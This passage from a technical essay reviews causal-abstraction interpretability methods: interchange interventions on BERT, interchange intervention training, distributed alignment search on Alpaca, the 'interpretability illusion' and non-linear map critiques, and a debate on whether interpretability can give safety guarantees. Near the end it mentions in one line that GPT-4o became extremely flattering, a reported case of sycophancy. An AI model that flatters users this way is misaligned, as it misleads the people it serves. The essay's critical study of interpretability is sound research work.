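Geiger and colleagues looked for *lexrel* in 36 places, at each of the 12 layers above the two nouns and the marker that opens the input. Probes detected *lexrel* nearly everywhere, so they hardly narrowed the search. The researchers tried a random sample of interventions at each place, then chose the third layer above the second sentence's noun and ran all of the roughly seven million swaps there, one for each ordered pair of examples. They then searched for subsets of examples in which every swap gave the result the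 program predicts. The four largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

These four subsets do not overlap, and together they cover about 9% of the dataset. Geiger and colleagues calculate that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. That baseline is easy to beat because similar sentences produce similar vectors, so their swaps tend to succeed or fail together. The largest subset draws on only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. But the search may have missed larger subsets, because Geiger and colleagues tested only one place exhaustively, swapped whole vectors, and assumed that BERT stores the relation in the same place for every sentence. A later method with learned alignments led to a revised account of this result.

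The second experiment, by Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, used MQNLI, a dataset that pairs artificial sentences full of quantifiers, negation and modifiers, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". In its hardest version, the training set contains only what a simple symbolic model needs to solve the test set. BERT scored 88.5%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, scored 46.3% despite getting 99.4% on the training set, and BERT without its pretraining scored about 49%. Even a network built around the sentences' grammatical structure scored lower than BERT, at 80.2%.

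Here the causal model is a tree that computes the relation between matching phrases, such as the two object noun phrases, and combines these into a relation between the sentences. The researchers tested one phrase at a time on 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, making a million swaps for each location they tried. The best result was for the object noun phrase at BERT's fourth layer, where every swap within a subset of 383 examples matched the causal model. The LSTM's largest such subset had 7 examples. For the other twelve parts of the tree, BERT's largest subsets ranged from 55 to 214 examples.

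The two networks differ strikingly, but the evidence for this particular causal model is weaker. A variant in which the variable also draws on the first sentence's subject noun reached 372 examples, almost as many as the original. The researchers required each subset to contain at least one pair for which the swap should change the output, so a subset's size doesn't show how many of its swaps were demanding tests.

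### Do the models succeed because of the program?

In the lecture, Potts says that BERT succeeds on the negation problems because a simple program abstracts it. He stresses the word "because" and says he means it causally.

The experiments support the causal claim that, within the subsets, changing the vector at the chosen place changes BERT's answer in the way the program predicts. But the lecture's claim is about BERT's success on the task as a whole, and the four subsets cover less than a tenth of the examples. The paper's title says only that the models "partially embed" the theory, and Potts and his co-authors say in the MQNLI paper that their analysis holds only on the subsets they found.

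The claim also concerns why a model generalises well, which interventions on one trained model cannot settle without a comparison between models that have the structure and models that lack it. BERT and the LSTM offer such a comparison, but they differ in many other ways, including pretraining. Geiger and colleagues provide a better one, and it counts against the claim. When they trained BERT on extra MQNLI examples, made by exchanging phrases between sentences, it solved the task perfectly but had a very low IIA for the causal model they tested. BERT may have implemented the same program elsewhere in the network, but success did not require the program at the tested location.

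### Training a network to fit the causal model

A failed intervention shows what the network should have done, so it can also serve as a training example. In the lecture's illustration, copying L3 gives 4 when the causal model says 14. Interchange intervention training (IIT) treats 14 as the correct answer and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Geiger and colleagues write the loss as:

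L(θ) = Σ Loss( IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N_θ, b, s, Π(V)) ), summing over pairs (b, s)

where θ stands for the network's weights. If this loss is zero for every pair, the causal model abstracts the network. The converse doesn't hold. In the "p and q" example, a single update raised IIA from 81.25% to 100% although the loss was still above zero.

The error signal travels backwards from the output as in ordinary training until it reaches the swapped value. There it continues into the source run, which computed that value, while the signal through the other units goes back into the base run. Both runs use the same weights, so weights below the swap can receive two updates. Potts describes this as a double update to L3. Strictly, the weights leading directly into L3 get their signal only from the source run, because the swap replaced the base run's value there. The double update occurs in weights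 further down that feed both L3 and other units.

The main test was MNIST pointer-value retrieval. The input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The training set leaves out certain digits in certain corners, and the test set includes those combinations. The researchers divided an early layer of an image network into quarters and aligned each quarter with the digit beneath it.

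| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Test IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| IIT without swaps between corners | 0.09 | 16.88 |

Multi-task training teaches the network to encode each digit in a form that a linear probe can read. On its own, it did not improve test accuracy, which fits the earlier point that a network can encode information without using it.

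The last row suggests that the gain came largely from copying values from one corner to another, which exposes the network to digits in places where they never appeared in the training images. Data augmentation, which does much the same with the images themselves, reached 90.9%. IIT therefore does far better than ordinary training, but it beats data augmentation, the most similar alternative, by about three points, or five when combined with multi-task training.

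In ReaSCAN, the second benchmark, a network must turn a command and a grid of objects into a series of moves. The causal model has variables for the target's size, colour and shape and for its distance from the agent. On new colour combinations, networks given standard training got 56.0% of action sequences exactly right, and those given IIT with multi-task training got 80.4%. The same change in training raised the score from 41.7% to 74.8% on new size combinations, from 0% to 14.7% on new directions, and from 5.7% to 25.8% on new lengths. IIT alone reached only 0.3% on new directions and 10.2% on new lengths.

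These results come from small networks and from tasks whose correct algorithm the researchers already knew, so they offer limited support for the scorecard's claim about better models. Potts also lists uses in model distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and in teaching models about the letters inside words. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Causal Abstraction* that no state-of-the-art model yet has an architecture or training loss designed around interpretability.

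The course notebook, "IIT Equality", covers a causal abstraction analysis of its toy tasks and then how to train a network with IIT. A newer notebook accompanies the 2025 paper and is part of pyvene, the Stanford NLP group's library for intervening on neural networks. It uses the same four-item task as the CS 221M slides, with three shapes as the possible items, so there are 81 inputs. The code checks a network with hand-set weights against the causal model on every intervention, including all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. It then moves on to a trained network, whose weights can't be understood by reading them.

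### One theory for many methods

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced the underlying formal definition, "constructive abstraction", in 2019. It groups the low-level model's variables into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, and allows some to be ignored. An intervention on a cluster must have the same effect as the matching intervention on the high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues showed in 2025 that every such abstraction breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that make no difference. In the addition network, for example, L2 is a variable to drop.

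Their paper extends the theory to features spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They also claim it unifies much of interpretability research, including activation patching, mediation analysis, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering. The summary of the first version, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), mentioned mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations, but not scrubbing, autoencoders or steering.

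The claim is strongest for activation patching, which is usually another name for an interchange intervention on a network. Mediation analysis also fits well. Researchers use it to measure how much of an input's effect on the output passes through some internal part, which they can do by giving that part the value it takes on the source input and leaving the actual input unchanged.

The other methods fit causal abstraction less neatly. A sparse autoencoder would count as an exact translation of a network's activations only if it reconstructed them perfectly, which never happens in practice. Steering can push a vector to values that no real input produces. It may also change the network's behaviour through a vector that is identical for every input; an interchange intervention there would have no effect, because it would replace the vector with an identical one. Geiger and colleagues accept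 that researchers may learn from a successful steering experiment how to control a network without learning how it reasons.

Causal scrubbing is the most instructive case because it also tests a hypothesis about a network's algorithm. It replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. To test S1, for example, a researcher would replace L3's value with one from another input that has the same x + y, and expect the output to stay the same. Researchers use the high-level model only to choose the inputs and don't intervene on it. Geiger and colleagues therefore represent scrubbing with a much simpler causal model, whose only variables are the input, whether scrubbing took place, and the output.

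This shows that one mathematical language can describe both methods, but not that they accept the same hypotheses. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares the two with a third approach, locally consistent abstractions, and shows that each of the three accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

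This can happen, for example, if the addition network is changed to output x + y + z + 1. Scrubbing would leave its outputs unchanged and so accept the hypothesis that the network computes S1 + w. An interchange intervention would give 15 where the causal model predicts 14, and so reject the hypothesis. Scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it also feeds random values into the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. An interchange test of S1 alone leaves those parts as they were in the base run and can miss their influence.

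## Distributed alignment search and the dispute over what it shows

### When no set of units is the right one

An interchange intervention tests only the alignment the researcher chose, and a large network has far too many possible alignments to try them all. One BERT vector holds 768 numbers, so about 10²³¹ sets of units could play the role of a single variable. In the closing Stanford lecture, Potts says that even "astronomical" understates the problem. He considers it a deeper limit that a variable may not correspond to any set of units, because the network may spread it over many units that also carry parts of other variables.

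Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with both limits. Their smallest example is another two-unit network that computes "p and q", this time with different weights:

h1 = cos 20° · p − sin 20° · q ≈ 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = sin 20° · p + cos 20° · q ≈ 0.34p + 0.94q

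The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. This value is 0.08 when both inputs are true and at most −0.52 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The causal model is the same as before, and the obvious alignment again pairs its variables for p and q with h1 and h2. The base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Copying the variable for p from the source gives the causal model two true values, so it outputs "true". Copying h1 gives the network 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it outputs "false". Pairing p with h2 instead gives −0.86, which is even further from a "true" output.

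The weights rotate the input by 20°, so rotating the hidden vector back by 20° gives new coordinates y1 = p and y2 = q. Copying y1 from the source changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the network outputs 0.08, or "true". All 32 possible single-variable interventions now match the causal model, compared with 30 under the obvious alignment. Relabelling can't fix this network, but it would fix the easier case in Potts's lecture, where the researcher has only paired the variables with the hidden units in the wrong order.

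### Learning the rotation

DAS learns the rotation by gradient descent. The network's weights stay frozen. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates the hidden vectors from both runs, replaces some coordinates of the base vector with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

h* = R⁻¹( P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s) )

Here h(b) and h(s) are the base and source vectors and R is the rotation matrix. P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, while P₀ does the reverse. The network computes its output from h*, and the loss measures how far that output is from the causal model's. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of loss to change the network, whereas DAS changes only R. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the original units, so one unit can contribute to several variables. The researcher must still choose the layer and the number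 of coordinates for each variable.

### Equality, and a second look at entailment

The first experiment used the four-item task from the CS 221M slides, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A network with 16 units per layer solved it perfectly. At the first layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for a program that computes both equalities and then compares them. A search through neighbouring groups of ordinary units reached 60%, and the alignment to ordinary units closest to the learned one scored 73%. A rival program, which copies the first item and does the rest of the computation in the final step, never scored above 55%.

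Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation to see whether the variable for "A equals B" contained a separate record of A. IIA was 51%, about the same as guessing, so the network appeared to store whether A and B were equal without storing A and B themselves.

The same check changed the account of how BERT solves the negation problems. In the ninth-layer vector for the [CLS] token, which opens the input, DAS found 256 coordinates for the relation between the two nouns and another 256 for negation, again with an IIA of 100%. But this time a second rotation split the relation into a representation of each noun, with an IIA of up to 98%. The apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" that held the identities of the two words.

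Potts tells students that BERT's solution is therefore brittle, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because later layers could still compute a general relation from the two nouns. In the 2020 study, BERT also did well on negated examples whose nouns were missing from its extra training. That study's exhaustive test was at a noun's position in an earlier layer, so the new result concerns a different part of the network.

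The perfect scores also need some caution because they are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation. The nine brute-force scores printed for BERT are identical to those for the equality network, which is probably a copying error.

Another test used networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The paper concludes that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results for the largest networks suggest otherwise, and later critics pursued this problem.

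### Alpaca and the price question

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which removes the need to guess how many coordinates a variable takes. It learns a mask over the coordinates along with the rotation. The mask starts out soft, so a coordinate can be partly swapped, and hardens during training until each coordinate is either included or excluded. In successful runs, each variable occupied 5–10% of the space.

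They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, and Alpaca gets 85% of these questions right. The researchers wrote four programs that always give the correct answer, so the answers alone could not show which one Alpaca follows.

| Program | What the aligned variables store | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
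|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both limits, as one interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The two boundary programs are compatible, because the first leaves one comparison to the final step. Both do much better than the alternatives. The paper attributes Alpaca's "near-perfect" performance to a simple algorithm, but "near-perfect" is an overstatement, since Alpaca gets 15% of the questions wrong.

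The strongest evidence comes from tests that changed the prompt. A rotation trained on the limits $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on the limits $2.51 and $5.51, without retraining. Alignments also transferred to prompts with irrelevant text in front and to prompts that asked for "True" or "False", with an IIA of 0.83 in both cases. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered incorrectly, IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that the model was using much the same mechanism and narrowly missing the answer.

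Reviewers asked whether IIA was a trustworthy measure, so Wu and colleagues repeated the search on an untrained model of the same design. IIA reached 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. They also found a direction that pushed the untrained model towards the words "dog" and "give". On the changed prompts, the untrained model's IIA fell to zero, so a high score on one kind of prompt is weak evidence by itself.

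Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a summary of the project, acknowledges that researchers had to supply the candidate programs, which they often could not do for a realistic task. Searching several tokens together was also not feasible, because the rotation matrix for a single token's vector already had 16.8 million entries, and that number grows with the square of the vector's length.

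### The "interpretability illusion"

A learned alignment might reveal a variable that the network uses, or it might give the experimenter a new way to steer the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-unit network to show how the second case could be mistaken for the first. For an input x, the hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. Normally the output comes entirely from h3, because h1 is not connected to the output and h2 is connected but always zero.

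Swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. We would expect the same output from replacing x, even though the swap did not change h3. The difference between the inputs came from h1, which normally has no effect on the output, and reached the output through h2, which is normally inactive.

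Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They used sentences that describe Mary and John going to a store and stop just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP at layer 8, a block that processes each token position separately, contributes little. They trained one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its output. The second column shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

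| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect, but swapping everything in the MLP did not. They produced an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They did not conclude that DAS is useless, because the direction it found in the residual stream passed their tests.

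Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations normally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a method for studying distributed representations should be able to describe this. Unlike Makelov and colleagues, they take the 4% of answers flipped in GPT-2 to mean that DAS found almost nothing in the MLP. Their own run gave a similar 4% there and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components often share a job and that three components, each with an effect of nearly 50%, would together change the answer.

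In their reply, Wu and colleagues also apply the test to Makelov and colleagues' own three-unit network. They remove from h3 the part that cannot affect the output, swap what is left, and get 1.8 instead of 5, which makes even the obviously correct unit look illusory. But the 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than unit length. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping the whole subspace it spans, which gives 5. Wu and colleagues wrongly claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse. However, the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

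The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only produce one memorised answer. The GPT-2 Small experiment doesn't have this flaw, because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

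The remaining disagreement is about plausibility. The MLP can be described as containing two copies of the name-position signal that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think it is unlikely to happen in every MLP between two communicating parts of a network. Their comparison with a whole-activation swap takes little compute and is worth running either way. Geiger co-wrote the reply and is also an author of the critique's 2024 conference version.

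### What happens without the straight lines

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows curved ones as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

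- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- Every output is reachable from some hidden state at each layer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input leaves a unique hidden state, a sufficiently complex map can recover the inputs, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and return a hidden state that produces that output. The map then performs the computation credited to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not establish that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

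Their experiments show that learning one is often possible. On the equality task, linear maps reproduced the earlier pattern, in which IIA fell at deeper layers. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared, and IIA exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on the Mary and John task. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

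Two results limit this criticism. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. And the theorem doesn't cover rotations, the only maps that DAS and Boundless DAS used in the experiments above. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features of interest are linear. But that belief is then an assumption of the analysis, which a good score can't fully confirm. Linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

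The same argument was made about probes. A powerful alignment map can learn the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can learn the labels, and intervening on the network doesn't remove this problem. Some remedies developed for probes also apply, and Sutter and colleagues note that a 2024 study co-written by Potts had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods. Testing whether an alignment transfers to new names, prompts and formats is a more direct check, and the Alpaca study's findings held up in several such tests.

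### DAS on a shared benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for locating a causal model's variables in language models. DAS did best overall, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary units. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first four rows come from multiple-choice science questions, and the last two from two-digit addition.

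| Variable and model | DAS | Learned selection of ordinary units | Learned selection of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Position of the answer, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) |
| Position of the answer, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| Carried one, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
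| Carried one, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

DAS leads the other methods, but not consistently. At the best layer, selecting ordinary units worked slightly better for the answer letter, and DAS trailed both alternatives on Gemma-2's addition. The low scores for the carried one might mean that the models don't add the way schoolchildren do, or that none of the methods found the variable. Geiger, a developer of DAS, is joint first author of the benchmark. All the methods in the table used training data to maximise the score that MIB reports, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour DAS, but it can't settle whether a high-scoring method found a variable the model uses or learned to steer the model's output.

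A follow-up competition suggests that researchers will not stick to rotations. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report significant gains from the only team that entered the part on causal variables. One of the team's improvements was a non-linear map. Hidden test data guards against simple memorisation, but Sutter and colleagues' objection applies fully to such maps.

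### Can this lead to guarantees?

Potts ends the unit as he began it, with the hope that understanding a model's mechanisms will make safety guarantees possible. The evidence from DAS still falls far short of such guarantees. For Alpaca, the best program failed to predict the outcome of about one in ten interventions on a narrow task the researchers had designed.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in May 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that the goal itself is misguided. Three months later, Potts published *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, in which he answers sceptics in general but doesn't mention Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, and he thanks Geiger for comments. He mentions no other tie to Goodfire in it.

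Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is that a model that fills terabytes is unlikely to have an accurate explanation that fits in a paragraph. If it did, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. They compare this to meteorology, where researchers also study a complex system and don't track every molecule. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to explain. His comparison shows that the project is reasonable to attempt, but not that the explanations will be short. DAS partly avoids the objection by explaining one behaviour at a time, but a collection of such explanations would not guarantee anything about behaviour nobody had thought to study.

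The critics add that a simplified explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Potts's essay does not directly answer this objection. It is the most serious objection to the hope for guarantees, because even a very high average IIA is compatible with failure in a rare and important situation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include image-attribution maps that barely changed when researchers randomised parts of the network, and a months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model whose findings held up poorly when the question format changed. They also note that Google DeepMind gave this work lower priority in March 2025, after sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Potts lists successes, including a 2013 attribution method that helped produce a leading image classifier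 and research on attention that led to better architectures. But he counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, while the critics are attacking the attempt to reverse-engineer mechanisms, so both could be right about the kind of work they mean.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns across many neurons without first explaining the circuits behind them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he also has a stake in the comparison. DAS is closer to this approach than their contrast between neurons and patterns suggests, since it also works with directions spread across a whole vector. Unlike representation engineering, though, DAS starts from a proposed algorithm.

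On safety, Potts concedes most of the point: "I still don't have a success story to point to here." His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, with no publicly known help from an analysis of its mechanisms. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams doing adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. He is considerably less confident here than in the 2023 lectures, although he still expects behavioural testing to prove inadequate as the stakes rise.
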